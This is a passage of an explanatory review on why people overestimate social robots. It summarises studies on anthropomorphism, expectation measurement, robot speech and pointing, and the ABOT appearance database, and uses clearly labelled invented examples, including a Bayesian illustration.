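# Why people overestimate social robots: the expectations gap created by human-like appearance and behaviour

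## What the expectations gap is and how it is measured

A robot that greets a visitor with "Hi, how are you?" may be unable to answer when the visitor returns the question, or even to understand speech. Malle, Fischer and colleagues use this example in their 2020 book chapter, *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, to explain why people overestimate robots. Nearly everyone the visitor has heard ask that question could also understand the reply and keep up a conversation, so the visitor tends to expect the same of the robot, even though an engineer may have programmed only the greeting.

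Social robots are built to interact with people through speech, gaze, gesture or other social behaviour. Their possible uses include healthcare, therapy, teaching, customer service and companionship. Most people have never dealt with one and know robots mainly from films and television, according to the University of Skövde's *What do you expect from a social robot?* (2024).

People who meet a social robot form a mental model of it, an idea of how it behaves and what it can do, and use this model to predict what the robot will do. They often base it partly on what they know about other people. Attributing human traits, abilities or states of mind to something that is not human is called anthropomorphism. The expectations gap is the difference between what people expect a robot to be able to do and what it can do, and it is positive when they expect too much. Some researchers call this gap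 expectation discrepancy (e.g. Berzuk and Young, 2023, *Clarifying Social Robot Expectation Discrepancy*).

Anthropomorphism and the expectations gap can occur separately, though they are easy to confuse. A family that names its robot vacuum cleaner anthropomorphises it but may still know exactly what it can clean. Another family may see nothing human in the machine and still wrongly think it can climb stairs.

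### The gap for one ability

For any single ability the gap is a subtraction:

**gap = expected performance − actual performance**

People's expectations and the robot's actual performance must be measured in the same unit, which is harder than it looks. The question "Out of 100 sentences spoken at normal volume, how many will the robot understand?" provides a unit, which "How good is the robot at conversation?" lacks.

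Take an imaginary museum robot that answers visitors' questions. All the figures below are invented.

| Ability | Expected | Actual | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentences understood, out of 100 | 90 | 50 | +40 |
| Typed factual questions answered correctly, out of 100 | 55 | 95 | −40 |

The two gaps average to zero, the same score that perfectly accurate expectations would give, even though the visitors are badly wrong about both abilities. They will talk to the robot in long sentences that it cannot follow, and they will not ask it for the date of a painting, which it would get right. Dropping the minus sign before averaging gives 40, which reveals the error but doesn't show a designer that one expectation has to come down and the other has to go up.

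Averaging across people can hide just as much of the gap. If half the visitors expect the robot to understand 90 sentences and the other half expect 10, the average expectation is 50. If the robot understands 50, the average shows no gap, even though every visitor is wrong by 40. Such mixed groups are plausible, because *What did you expect?* (Rosén, 2024), a doctoral thesis at Skövde, found that people who had dealt with robots directly had different expectations from those who knew them only at second hand.

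Underestimating a robot can also cause harm. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, point out that a robot can close its eyes, as if it had stopped watching, while cameras elsewhere on its body keep recording. People expect the robot to have the same limits as a human body, but it doesn't have to. Anyone who believes the closed eyes mean it can't see has underestimated it, and may lose privacy as a result.

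In *Expectation vs. Reality*, Ricci draws two overlapping circles, one for everything a person assumes a robot can do and one for everything it can do. The share of the expectation circle inside the reality circle measures how realistic the person's view is. The share of the reality circle inside the expectation circle measures how much the person knows about the robot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a visitor credits a robot with ten abilities and is right about four, while the robot has sixteen. The visitor's view is 40 per cent realistic and covers 25 per cent of what the robot can do. Unlike a single score, the circles separate overestimation from underestimation, but they treat each ability as either present or absent, so they cannot represent a robot that understands half of what it hears.

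Matching expectations to abilities is a precondition of a good interaction, according to *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (2025), but it does not guarantee one. If visitors correctly expect a robot to do very little, there is no gap, and the interaction may still go badly.

### Where the expectations come from

Much of the research draws on two psychological theories. The older is the Media Equation, which Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass of Stanford University set out in a 1996 book of the same name. They argued that people apply the social rules they use with each other to computers and other media, without thinking about it. The related research programme is called "computers are social actors". Its experiments used ordinary computers with no face or body. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a review of on-screen conversational agents, lists several of the effects they found.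 People preferred a computer that displayed flattering text to one that did not. They liked a computer better when it praised another computer than when it praised itself. When experimenters put a person and a computer on the same team by giving them the same colour, the person thought better of the computer and cooperated with it more.

Reeves and Nass argued that people respond socially to computers out of habit, because a few social cues set off a well-practised response before the person has considered whether it makes sense. They did not conclude that people thought the computer had feelings. Speech, gesture, behaviour and appearance can all serve as cues, and a robot usually offers all of them together, as Horstmann and Krämer (2019) note in *Great Expectations?*. On this theory, a robot should draw stronger social responses than a desktop computer that displays text.

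The habit may wear off, however. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, directly repeated the original study and found that participants no longer treated desktop computers as if they were human. Heyselaar suggests that the theory may hold only for technology that is still new. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* summarises another proposal, that people who spend a lot of time with machines gradually form separate habits for them and stop applying the ones they use with people. Social robots probably still count as new, since many people have talked to a smart speaker but far fewer to a robot with a face. But a result from a 2005 robot study may not apply to users who grew up with talking machines.

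The Media Equation does not by itself produce an expectations gap. A visitor who answers "fine, thanks" to the greeting robot is following a rule of politeness, and Malle and colleagues observe that people sometimes do this while knowing that they are talking to a machine. The gap appears when the visitor also assumes that the robot understood the answer. Malle and colleagues call this step an expanded inference. When people see a higher-level ability, they assume the robot also has the more basic abilities that a human would need for it. They also assume that a robot with one skill has others that usually accompany it. Few parents would think to check whether a robot that tutors their child well can also notice the child choking on a toy, and it may be unable to.

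In 2007, Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo published a three-factor theory of when people anthropomorphise. The first factor is knowledge. People know best what it is like to be a person, so they draw on this knowledge first to make sense of something unfamiliar, and they correct it only as far as they have better information about the thing itself. They draw on it more readily the more the thing looks or moves like a human. The other two factors are motives. People want to predict and deal effectively with what is around them, so they anthropomorphise more when something is unpredictable and matters to them. They also want company, so lonely people anthropomorphise more than people with plenty of social contact.

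The theory predicts that people who walk past the greeting robot will differ in how they respond to it. The engineer who programmed the greeting can use detailed knowledge of the robot instead of the human template. A lost visitor who needs directions has a strong reason to work out what the robot will do, but little to go on except its face and voice. Malle and colleagues report that responses to robots vary with expertise and loneliness, which fits the theory, though other theories could explain the same pattern.

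The theory also helps to explain why the two gaps in the museum example point in opposite directions. If people start from a human template and correct it too little, their errors should follow the differences between human and machine abilities. *Human–Robot Interaction*, a standard textbook (Bartneck, Belpaeme and colleagues, 2024), describes those differences using Moravec's paradox, which says that what seems hard to people is relatively easy for machines, while what any young child can do is almost impossible for them. Someone reasoning from a human template will therefore expect too much of the robot at following a chat in a noisy hall and too little at reciting a thousand dates. The paradox fits conversation less well now that some robots speak using large language models, AI systems trained on text that can hold open-ended conversations, but it still fits much of what a robot has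 to do with its body.

James Young's group at the University of Manitoba has studied the origins of expectations from the designer's perspective. In an early version of this work, *Warning*, Schramm, Dufault and Young (2020) proposed that people with little experience of robots build expectations from a robot's superficial appearance and its actions, interpreting both through loosely related experience, such as films. In their account, people who notice the robot's limits are disappointed, while those who do not notice them trust it too much. A satisfaction survey would miss this second, more dangerous outcome because people who trust the robot too much do not complain.

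*Expecting the Expected* (Berzuk, Simon and Young, 2025) presents a model of how people form expectations of a robot and a taxonomy for classifying those expectations. It draws on theories from psychology and sociology about what people expect of each other, and on a review of existing work with robots. Designers can use the model to trace an expectation to its source. If visitors expect a greeting robot to understand them because it speaks in full sentences, changing its face will not help much, and if the expectation comes from films, changing how it speaks may not help either. To learn how large the gap is, someone still has to measure both what people expect and what the robot can do.

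### What researchers record

The most direct way to measure expectations is to ask people what they think a robot can do. In *Using Design Metaphors to Understand User Expectations of Socially Interactive Robot Embodiments*, Dennler et al. (2022) had participants rate statements about a robot, such as that it "is able to recognize emotions" or "is able to understand my behavior". The timing of the question matters. *Singing the Body Electric* (2024) cites earlier work in psychology and robotics showing that people form expectations of a new technology when they first see it, before they use it. Researchers who want to track how expectations change therefore ask both before and after the encounter.

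Huang and Moore (2024), in *Freedom comes at a cost?*, measured this gap at the University of Sheffield. Participants filled in an expectations questionnaire online. Later, 52 of them came to the laboratory and talked to Furhat, a robot head with a projected face that the experimenters can change. With each person, the robot answered science questions in one conversation, told jokes in another and ran a quiz in a third. Afterwards, participants rated the same abilities again on a five-point scale.

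| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The robot can foresee my actions | 3.62 | 1.43 |
| The robot can understand my emotions | 2.73 | 1.86 |
| The robot can recognise when I look at it or shift my gaze | 2.56 | 2.76 |
| The robot is able to understand me | 2.10 | 2.67 |

The top row belongs to a set of five statements about powers from fiction, and the average for that set fell from 2.6 to 1.7. The other three rows belong to a set of five about ordinary capabilities. The average for that set fell only from 2.7 to 2.5, which suggests mild disappointment, but within the set, people's belief that the robot could understand their emotions fell by nearly a point, while their belief that it could understand them at all rose by more than half a point. These results show the pattern from the invented museum example in real people. They also show that people don't always overestimate every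 ability of a social robot, since here they began with a low opinion of its understanding and raised it.

A questionnaire can easily measure the wrong thing, and Horstmann and Krämer complain that researchers have often confused what people want from a robot with what they expect from it. Someone may want a robot that cooks dinner and be quite certain that no robot on sale will do it. Syrdal (2018), in *The Impact of Social Expectation towards Robots on Human-Robot Interactions*, asked what people expected of the interaction, leaving aside what they thought the robot was. For example, a person can expect a robot to wait for its turn to speak without having an opinion on whether it has a mind.

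Attitude questionnaires are less directly related to the gap. The best known is the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale, which measures how uneasy people feel about robots. In *The effect of direct and extended contact on attitudes towards social robots*, participants completed it before and after a five-minute conversation about hair products with Pepper, a humanoid robot. They also took an implicit association test, which infers attitudes from how fast people sort words or pictures into categories. Neither instrument measures how well people expect a robot to perform, so the gap can't be calculated from their results. A negative attitude can even accompany high expectations, since a person may dislike robots because they overestimate what robots can do.

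Measuring behaviour has the advantage that people do not have to describe their own mental model. Malle and colleagues cite a study in which people were willing to unlock the door of a university dormitory for a talking robot that appeared to be delivering food. This is more informative than a questionnaire answer, because letting a stranger into a dormitory has consequences. But they may have believed the robot was a competent delivery agent, or just been polite or curious to see what it would do next. Researchers still dispute how far people's behaviour towards robots reflects what they believe.

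Since each of these methods has a blind spot, Rosén and colleagues at Skövde built a framework that combines them. It divides expectations into three factors: affect (what the person feels about the robot), cognitive processing (how they think about and make sense of it), and behaviour and performance (what they do with it and how that goes). For each factor, the framework proposes ways to collect data and specific metrics. The researcher compares the results to see whether the encounter confirmed or disconfirmed the person's expectations. This comparison provides most of the framework's value. If a visitor reported feeling at ease and rated the robot as a good listener, the ratings alone would suggest a satisfied user with accurate expectations, even if the visitor had cut every sentence down to three words by the end of the conversation.

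The framework also treats expectations as changeable. Rosén, quoted by the University of Skövde, observes that many studies measure people's views of robots only once, although expectations can change before, during and after an interaction. Rosén and colleagues applied the framework to two successive meetings between users and a robot. They found that expectations had changed and the second meeting went better overall, but also that the conversations had severe problems, such as the robot failing to recognise what users said.

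Rosén's thesis warns that previous experience shapes expectations so strongly that it can act as a confounding variable in experiments. If one group happens to contain more people who have met a robot before, it may rate the robot differently for that reason, and the researcher may wrongly attribute the difference to the robot's new face.

### The missing half of the subtraction

The expectations gap is the difference between what people expect of a robot and what it can do, but many studies measure only the expectation. Huang and Moore's table, for example, records what participants thought of the Furhat robot before and after talking to it, but not how many sentences it understood. The difference between the two columns therefore shows how far people changed their minds.

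Psychologists call this change of mind expectancy disconfirmation: people find something better or worse than they expected and judge it by that difference. It is worth studying, but it can be small even when the expectations gap is large. The invented museum robot understands 50 sentences out of 100, while visitors expect it to understand 90. If it nods at the right moments and gives vague replies that suit almost any question, visitors might leave believing it understood 85. Their expectation has fallen by only 5 and they are hardly disappointed, yet they still overestimate the robot by 35. The better a robot hides its failures, the more a study of disconfirmation will understate the gap.

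Some experimenters partly solve the problem of measuring the gap by controlling how the robot behaves. In *Expectations vs. actual behavior of a social robot*, Horstmann and Krämer (2020) had a robot display either poor or sophisticated social skills, so they knew which group of participants had met the more capable robot. But this doesn't show where either performance falls on the scale that people used to state their expectations.

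Ricci defines the reality circle as the robot's abilities as its creators understand them, but leaves open how anyone could measure the circles in the real world. Relying on the creators can mislead, because they usually know how the robot performs in good conditions, such as a quiet laboratory, and it may do worse in a noisy lobby. A fuller measurement would begin by choosing one ability and counting how often the robot succeeds at it in the place where people will meet it. The researcher would then ask newcomers to predict that count before they talk to the robot, and would compute the gap for each person separately. This is straightforward for understanding sentences or finding the right room. It is much harder for "understands my emotions", a kind of claim common in the questionnaires, because people may not agree on what counts as success.

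A robot's actual performance is difficult to define in a Wizard of Oz study, a widely used method in which a hidden person controls a robot that participants take to be autonomous. Researchers use the method to find out how people would respond to abilities that no robot has yet, or to make sure that the robot behaves the same way with everyone. Such a robot performs very well if the ability in question is giving sensible answers in the room, but it scores zero if the ability is giving sensible answers by itself, and then the whole of the participants' expectation counts as gap. Ricci notes that a seemingly complex robot controlled by a person from a distance can have a smaller reality circle than a robot vacuum cleaner. Many studies combine human control with autonomy. In Sheffield, the experimenter sat behind a black curtain and pressed buttons to start and end the conversations, while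 software ran the dialogue.

The method can also widen the gap outside the laboratory. Malle and colleagues consider the resulting misperceptions rarely harmful, but they add that these contribute to false beliefs and inflated expectations, and that researchers do not always explain the deception thoroughly at the end. A participant who gets no such explanation may go home believing that the robot could converse. Rosén found that experience with social robots can prime people for their next encounter, so a later study that recruits this participant may measure an expectation that the earlier experiment created.

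## The 2016 Cornell experiments: what people assume about a robot that speaks and takes turns

In *Human Expectations of Social Robots* (2016), a two-page conference paper, Minae Kwon, Malte Jung and Ross Knepper of Cornell University argued that people who meet a robot with social abilities generalise from their mental models of humans and come to expect far more than the robot can do. They called this an expectations gap and warned that, if nobody corrects for it, people and robots could collaborate less well as the robots improve. Much robotics research assumes instead that people will work better with robots as the robots become more capable.

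Kwon and colleagues ran two studies, with 674 participants in all, on how people form and adjust mental models of robots. They found that a robot's appearance and behaviour both influence these models. From this they inferred that a robot can give people a wrong idea of its overall abilities just by displaying a few human abilities, such as speaking and taking turns in conversation.

The warning about collaboration goes beyond these results, because the studies examined mental models and did not test how well people worked with a robot. An invented example shows the reasoning behind it. Suppose a kitchen robot fetches things for a cook. The first version has buttons and no voice. It understands no spoken requests, and the cook expects it to understand none. The second version talks and understands 30 spoken requests out of 100, but the cook, who has heard it speak, expects it to understand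 85. The robot can now do more, but the gap between what the cook expects and what it understands has grown from 0 to 55 requests out of 100. The cook used to get a pan by pressing a button, but may now ask for one and find that the robot hasn't moved.

The second kitchen may not stay worse for long. After a bad morning the cook may go back to the buttons for anything urgent, and from then on the 30 requests that get through are a gain. The warning will come true only if people keep their mistaken idea of what the robot can do for some time, or give up on it altogether, and the harm from the failures outweighs the benefit of the new ability. A direct test would have people do a shared task with robots that differ in social skill but are equally good at the task, and would measure how well the work was done.

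Research on how people talk to each other offers some indirect support. *Human Mental Models of Humanoid Robots* (Lee, Lau and colleagues, 2005) describes an earlier experiment in which people spent less time describing a landmark to someone they thought already knew it. Someone who wrongly believes that a robot knows the building might likewise give it too little information. But Lee and colleagues warn against assuming this, since a person may credit a robot with the same knowledge as a human and still talk to it differently.

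### From one ability to the rest

Malle and colleagues call this step from a few abilities to many an expanded inference. For example, a robot may wait until a visitor has finished speaking before it answers. A person who answers at the right moment has normally followed what the other was saying and can remember it a minute later, so the visitor concludes that the robot understood and will remember.

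Both conclusions are reasonable about people, whose abilities develop together over years, but engineers add a robot's abilities one at a time. An engineer can make a robot take turns by having it play its next line after the microphone picks up half a second of silence, which requires neither understanding nor memory. Grammatical sentences are just as weak a sign, according to Malle and colleagues, because a robot can produce them without understanding what they mean or how conversations work.

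They make the same point about gaze. When a listener looks where the speaker is looking, the speaker takes this as a sign that the listener has understood. A simple algorithm can turn a robot's head in the right direction, and people tend to read that movement as understanding too. Malle and colleagues think people find it hard to imagine a being whose abilities do not build on each other.

Satellite navigation systems are a counterexample, since they speak in fluent sentences but few drivers expect them to chat. People can evidently learn that a particular kind of machine talks without understanding much, at least when they have used it for years and it has no face.

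Other responses are closer to the habits that Reeves and Nass described. According to Malle and colleagues, people first meeting a human-like robot follow its gaze or take its visual perspective more or less automatically. Someone who glances where the robot's head is pointing may still deny, if asked, that it can see anything. People also infer abilities from a robot's body, taking arms as a sign that it can act and a face as a sign that it can feel.

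Generalising from people is a reasonable strategy. *Singing the Body Electric* points out that mental models let people use technically complex systems naturally. A newcomer to robots has few models to draw on other than those of people. Overestimating people can even help them. Malle and colleagues observe that caregivers who expect slightly too much of an infant can help its abilities develop, and that high expectations can help pupils learn. They add that, as of 2020, robots did not benefit in this way. Visitors who treat the greeting robot as if it could hold a conversation do not help it learn to do so.

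Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer think that people often interpret social robots as characters, and that those who do are prone to overestimate what the robots can do (Stanford University, 2023). Clark gives the example of telling someone where something is, which people do by combining descriptions, gestures, eye gaze and mutual attention. He expects that it will be very hard to make robots equally skilful at this. Adults do it so easily that they may not consider that a talking robot could lack the ability.

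### How far one greeting should move an estimate

Bayes' rule, which specifies how much a piece of evidence should change an estimate, makes the visitor's inference explicit. The figures below are invented for illustration.

A visitor to a museum thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the robot at the door understands speech. The robot then greets her in a fluent sentence. Going by the people she has known, she assumes that a robot that understands speech would have a 90 per cent chance of speaking this fluently, and one that does not would have only a 10 per cent chance. Her new estimate should be:

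**P(understands, given fluent speech) = (0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69**

One sentence has raised the visitor's estimate that the robot understands speech from 20 to 69 per cent. She then asks where the cloakroom is, and the robot tells her when the museum opened. She assumes that a robot that understands speech would give such a useless answer 10 per cent of the time, and that one that does not would give it 80 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, her estimate falls to 22 per cent.

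An engineer standing next to her also starts at 20 per cent and disagrees with her about only one number. He knows how easy it is to record greetings, so he assumes that a robot that understands nothing would still have a 60 per cent chance of speaking fluently.

| Estimated chance that the robot understands speech | Visitor | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the greeting | 20% | 20% |
| After the greeting | 69% | 27% |
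| After the useless answer | 22% | 4% |

The visitor's arithmetic is correct, but she used 10 per cent, which is about right for people and far too low for robots with recorded greetings. It would be a better guess for a robot that speaks through a large language model, though she still could not infer much from its fluent speech about whether it can see the cloakroom.

The example also shows why the wrong estimate can last. If the hall is noisy, the visitor may assume that even a robot that understands speech would give a useless answer 40 per cent of the time. The same failure then lowers her estimate only to 53 per cent. If she returns the greeting and walks on, she gets no further evidence and her estimate stays at 69 per cent. Many people who meet a robot in a lobby or shop probably do the same.

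Few visitors work out probabilities at a museum door, and if Malle and colleagues are right about automatic inferences, some of their response involves no weighing of evidence. But the calculation still yields a testable prediction. If a cue and an ability go together in people, the cue should change people's estimates of that ability in a robot, even when the two are unrelated in the robot.

### Guessing what a robot knows from where it comes from

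Lee and colleagues tested such an inference with students at the University of Hong Kong to separate two explanations of why people respond socially to machines. If people react mindlessly to social cues, as in the Media Equation, similar cues should produce similar responses whatever the task. If they reason from a mental model, background information about a particular robot should change what they expect of it.

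Each student watched a video in which Pearl, a robot with moving lips, approached a Chinese experimenter and talked with her. One group learned that the robot came from a robotics institute at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and heard it speak Cantonese. The other group learned that it came from Columbia University in New York and heard it speak English. The researchers told both groups that the robot understood English, Cantonese and 16 other languages. The students then looked at photographs of 14 landmarks, such as the Statue of Liberty and the Hong Kong Cultural Centre, and estimated how likely the robot was to identify each one. A second experiment was the same except that it replaced Columbia with New York University, in case some students had not recognised Columbia's name.

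The table gives the students' average estimates.

| Landmarks familiar to | Experiment 1: New York robot | Experiment 1: Hong Kong robot | Experiment 2: New York robot | Experiment 2: Hong Kong robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in both cities | 92% | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| People in Hong Kong only | 64% | 83% | 77% | 88% |
| People in New York only | 58% | 57% | 68% | 69% |
| People in neither city | 34% | 48% | 49% | 56% |

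Lee and colleagues expected the students to credit each robot with knowing its home city, but they did so only for the Hong Kong robot. The students thought it more likely than the New York robot to recognise Hong Kong landmarks, by 19 points in the first experiment and 11 in the second. For New York landmarks, the two robots' scores were practically the same. The students also gave the Hong Kong robot higher estimates for landmarks that are obscure in both cities, so they may have had more confidence in the local robot generally. In the first experiment, they rated its speech recognition more highly. In the second, they rated the two robots' speech and communication alike, but the pattern in the estimates was the same, which counts against that explanation.

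The robot's origin and language always changed together, so the results don't show which of them the students based their assumptions on. The experiments recruited 60 and 48 students, but the statistical tests correspond to samples of only about 30 and 43.

The clearest result was that the students expected both robots to recognise what people recognise. In the first experiment they gave a robot, on average, an 83 per cent chance of identifying landmarks familiar to people in Hong Kong and a 48 per cent chance of identifying the rest. Lee and colleagues compared these estimates with those from the earlier study, in which students had judged how likely a person was to know the same 14 landmarks. The two sets of estimates were closely correlated, at 0.85 for the Hong Kong robot and 0.76 for the New York one, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

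A robot may not know famous landmarks better than obscure ones. If engineers load a city's register of historic buildings into it, it will have both the obscure buildings and the famous ones, and if they load nothing, it won't know even the Statue of Liberty. The students estimated that the robot knew more landmarks overall than a person would, but they still assumed that it was more likely to know the landmarks that people tend to know.

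It is unclear what the students thought was going on inside the robot. Lee and colleagues ask whether the students imagined that local engineers had put landmarks into a database, that the robot had visited the places, or that it had picked up the names along with the language. They suspect that people can be confident that a robot knows all about New York while having only a few weak ideas about how it could have learned this.

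### Small talk and a dropped meal

Tourist landmarks and language are both matters of knowledge, so it is reasonable to link them. *Perceived Robot Capability* (Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2015) examined a less plausible link, from a robot's conversation to its skill with its hands.

The researchers filmed a robot fetching a microwave meal from a kitchen while an actor washed dishes nearby, and made eight versions of the video. In half of them, the robot dropped the meal and left without acknowledging the mistake. In some versions the robot was silent. In others it used what the researchers call functional speech, about its own movements only, such as "Be careful, I'm going to move backwards." In others it made conversation, asking the actor, "Did you watch game 6 of the NBA finals?" The rest combined the two kinds of speech.

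The researchers recruited 225 people online and kept 186 after excluding those who failed questions about the videos or had already taken part in a study with the robot. Each person watched two of the eight videos, then rated on a seven-point scale how capable each robot was of 14 physical tasks, including laundry, lawn work and child care, and of a list of social tasks, such as understanding the participant's emotions. They also chose which of the two robots was more capable of each task.

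| Comparison | Average rating | Difference | How often participants chose the first robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social ability: speaking v. silent robot | 4.92 v. 2.02 | 2.91 | 85% |
| Physical ability: speaking v. silent robot | 4.74 v. 4.35 | 0.39 | 60% |
| Physical ability: successful v. failing robot | 5.30 v. 4.04 | 1.27 | 69% |

Participants thought that a robot that spoke was better at social tasks. They also thought it was better at housework, although speech adds nothing to a robot's ability to fold clothes. The effect of speech on the housework ratings was about a third as large as the effect of seeing the robot succeed or fail at a chore. Seeing it fail at a chore did not significantly lower participants' ratings of its social ability.

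The robot was the same machine in every video, so the difference between its ratings when speaking and when silent must reflect an error, but people may have underestimated the silent robot. One detail of the study suggests that overestimation was at least part of the error. Cha and colleagues used videos partly because the robot could not perform the task reliably enough for live demonstrations, yet participants who saw it succeed once rated its ability across the 14 tasks at 5.3 out of 7 on average.

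The study is usually most interesting to designers for its comparison of the two kinds of speech.

| Average rating of physical ability | Robot succeeded | Robot dropped the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Functional speech | 5.18 | 4.14 |
| Conversational speech | 5.59 | 3.93 |

Participants rated the robot higher when it made small talk than when it gave warnings if it succeeded, but lower if it dropped the meal. Their comments suggest why. Some remarked that the warnings revealed the robot's limitations, and those who had heard them were less surprised by the accident. Others thought it was inconsistent for the chatty robot to talk like a human but not acknowledge its mistake. Several found the warnings tiresome, which is a drawback for designers who hope to use them to keep expectations realistic.

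Cha and colleagues found no significant interaction between the factors, so the reversal shows only in the averages and may be chance. If it is real, it would be good evidence for the Cornell argument, because it would mean that being sociable can count against a robot. It also goes beyond what the Bayesian illustration predicts. There, the museum visitor's estimate falls much further than the engineer's after the useless answer, from 69 to 22 per cent, but it still ends up above his. Some other effect would be needed to put the chatty robot below the cautious one. Viewers may read more into the same accident when the robot seemed intelligent, or they may rate the robot lower because it disappointed them.

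A smaller study in the same paper tested speed. Participants watched the robot fetch the meal in 2.3 minutes or in half that time, which was well beyond what robots of the day could do. They noticed the difference, but their average rating of its physical ability rose only from 3.66 to 4.00, which was not statistically significant. One participant commented that speed "did not impact its ability to do other tasks". Cha and colleagues conclude that people make too little of a real improvement in speed and too much of speech, but the results don't support a claim that strong. Doubling the speed raised the rating by 0.34 points and speech raised it by 0.39 on the same scale, so a few lines of dialogue improved people's opinion of the robot's housework about as much as working twice as fast. The speech result was significant and the speed result was not, but the speed study had a final sample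 of only 14 people, against 186 in the speech study.

### Following a pointing finger

Both experiments measured what people thought of a robot they saw on video. *Humans vs. Robots* (Merwin, Hammack and colleagues, 2026) also used video, but it recorded where people looked and included a human for comparison. Studies of robot gestures rarely make this comparison, so they often show that people understand a robot's gesture without showing whether they respond to it as they would to a person's.

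Pointing is a good test case because it is only worth following if the person or robot pointing knows something and means to share it. People can safely assume this of each other. If they apply their expectations of humans to robots in full, they should follow a robot's pointing just as they follow a person's.

The researchers randomly assigned 106 participants, mostly women, with an average age of 19, to watch a human hand, a five-fingered robotic hand or a three-fingered robotic gripper. Each hand, in a neon green sleeve, reached out from behind a curtain and pointed at one of two boxes, or straight down in control trials. The screen then showed only the boxes for three seconds before a feathered wand appeared from one of them. The wand was equally likely to appear from either box, regardless of where the hand had pointed. An eye tracker recorded how long participants looked at each box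 during the three-second wait.

| Hand | Time on the box it had pointed at | Time on the other box | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 496 ms | 338 ms | 158 ms |
| Robotic, five fingers | 359 ms | 209 ms | 150 ms |
| Robotic gripper | 435 ms | 359 ms | 76 ms |

Participants who saw the human hand or the five-fingered robotic hand looked significantly longer at the box it had pointed at, by almost the same amount for each hand. For the gripper, the difference was about half as large and not significant. Merwin and colleagues conclude that people did not treat the gripper's movement as communication. That conclusion may be too strong, because the gripper's difference was in the same direction and the significant results (p = 0.03 and 0.039) were not far below the usual threshold. The gripper also could not extend one finger, so the whole hand turned towards the box. Participants may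 have been responding to the unfamiliar gesture as much as to the unfamiliar hand.

Earlier findings are mixed on how much a robot's hand matters. Merwin and colleagues cite studies in which even a plain robotic arm with a pointer guided people well through simple industrial tasks that involved picking up an object and placing it somewhere. In another study, a person and a robot with a rigid hand made identical gestures, and misinterpretations were 18 per cent more common with the robot. Resemblance to a human hand seems to matter less when the task makes the gesture's meaning obvious.

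Participants also rated the hands on a five-point scale of human-likeness, where both robotic hands scored 2.13 and the human hand scored 3.08. Their eyes followed the five-fingered robotic hand almost exactly as they followed the human one, but they rated it no more human-like than the gripper. Their trust in the hand they had watched didn't predict how much they followed its pointing. Trust depended mainly on how intelligent and likeable they thought the hand was. Before the researchers adjusted for such impressions, people trusted the five-fingered robotic hand more than the human one, but the trust questionnaire was designed for automated systems and may not suit a human arm.

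## Ratings of many robots: what people infer from a body and a face

Merwin and colleagues compared two robotic hands, and Cha and colleagues filmed one robot. Experiments with so few machines can't show which features of a robot's appearance change what people expect of robots in general. To find out, researchers have collected pictures of hundreds of robots and asked thousands of people about them. *What is Human-like?* (Phillips, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) presented the best-known collection, the Anthropomorphic Robot Database (ABOT), which now holds pictures of 251 robots.

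### How human a robot looks

Malle (2019), in *Perceived Mind and Morality of Machines*, describes how the ABOT researchers scored the robots. They took 29 features of appearance from earlier work and kept the 16 that people could judge reliably, such as arms, eyes and eyelashes. They then recruited 1,216 people online, each of whom judged 50 or more robots on a single feature, such as whether each had a mouth. About 25 people judged each feature of each robot. A robot's score for a feature is the share of those people who saw it, so a score of 0.60 for the mouth means that about 15 out of 25 people saw one.

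Each robot is thus described by 16 numbers. Many of these rise and fall together, since a robot with fingers nearly always has hands and arms too. The researchers used principal components analysis, which replaces many related measurements with a few underlying dimensions, and found three groups of features that together account for 73.5 per cent of the variation in the 16 numbers.

| Group | Features |
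|---|---|
| Body | Torso, arms, hands, fingers, legs |
| Face | Head, face, eyes, mouth |
| Surface | Skin, head hair, eyebrows, eyelashes, nose, clothing, signs of gender |

The nose and eyebrows fall in the same group as the skin, not the face, probably because designers rarely add them unless they want the robot to pass for a person. The original database also had a fourth group for wheels and treads, according to Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026, *RoSIP*), who have since extended the database.

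A different group of 144 participants rated how physically human-like the robots looked, again with each person judging 50 or more. The scale runs from 0 to 100, where 100 would be a robot that nobody could tell from a human, according to Communications of the ACM. The three groups of features predict 80 per cent of the differences in these scores. This allowed the researchers to build an online tool that estimates the score of a new robot.

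Nao, a small plastic humanoid, scores 0.97 for its body because almost everyone saw arms, legs and a torso. It scores 0.88 for its face, but only 0.04 for its surface because it has no skin or hair. Its overall human-likeness score is 45.9. The table compares it with five other robots, using Malle's figures.

| Robot | Body | Face | Surface | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nao | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 45.9 |
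| Metal Rebel | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 45.1 |
| Flobi | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 46.3 |
| Furhat | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 63.4 |
| Erica | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 89.6 |
| Twendy One | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 29.8 |

Erica has about as much of a body as Nao and only a slightly fuller face, yet it scores 44 points higher, so skin, hair and the like must account for most of the difference. Furhat, the robot head from the Sheffield study, has practically no body, yet people rate it as more human-like than Nao. The remaining 20 per cent matters for a robot like Twendy One, whose three group scores are close to Nao's but which people rated 16 points less human-like. The groups record whether a robot has a part but not the part's shape or proportions, which may explain the difference.

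Nao, Metal Rebel and Flobi are nearly equal in human-likeness, although Nao is a complete small figure, Metal Rebel is a body with hardly any face, and Flobi is mostly a face. If human-likeness alone determined what people expect of a robot, people would expect about the same of all three.

### Which features suggest which abilities

Malle's group doubted that they would. To test this, the researchers first needed a way to measure which mental abilities people attribute to a robot. Across four studies, people's judgments of more than 70 mental capacities in humans, animals and robots consistently fell into three clusters. Affect covers feelings such as pain and joy. Moral and social cognition includes telling right from wrong. Reality interaction means dealing with the world by perceiving, learning, acting and communicating.

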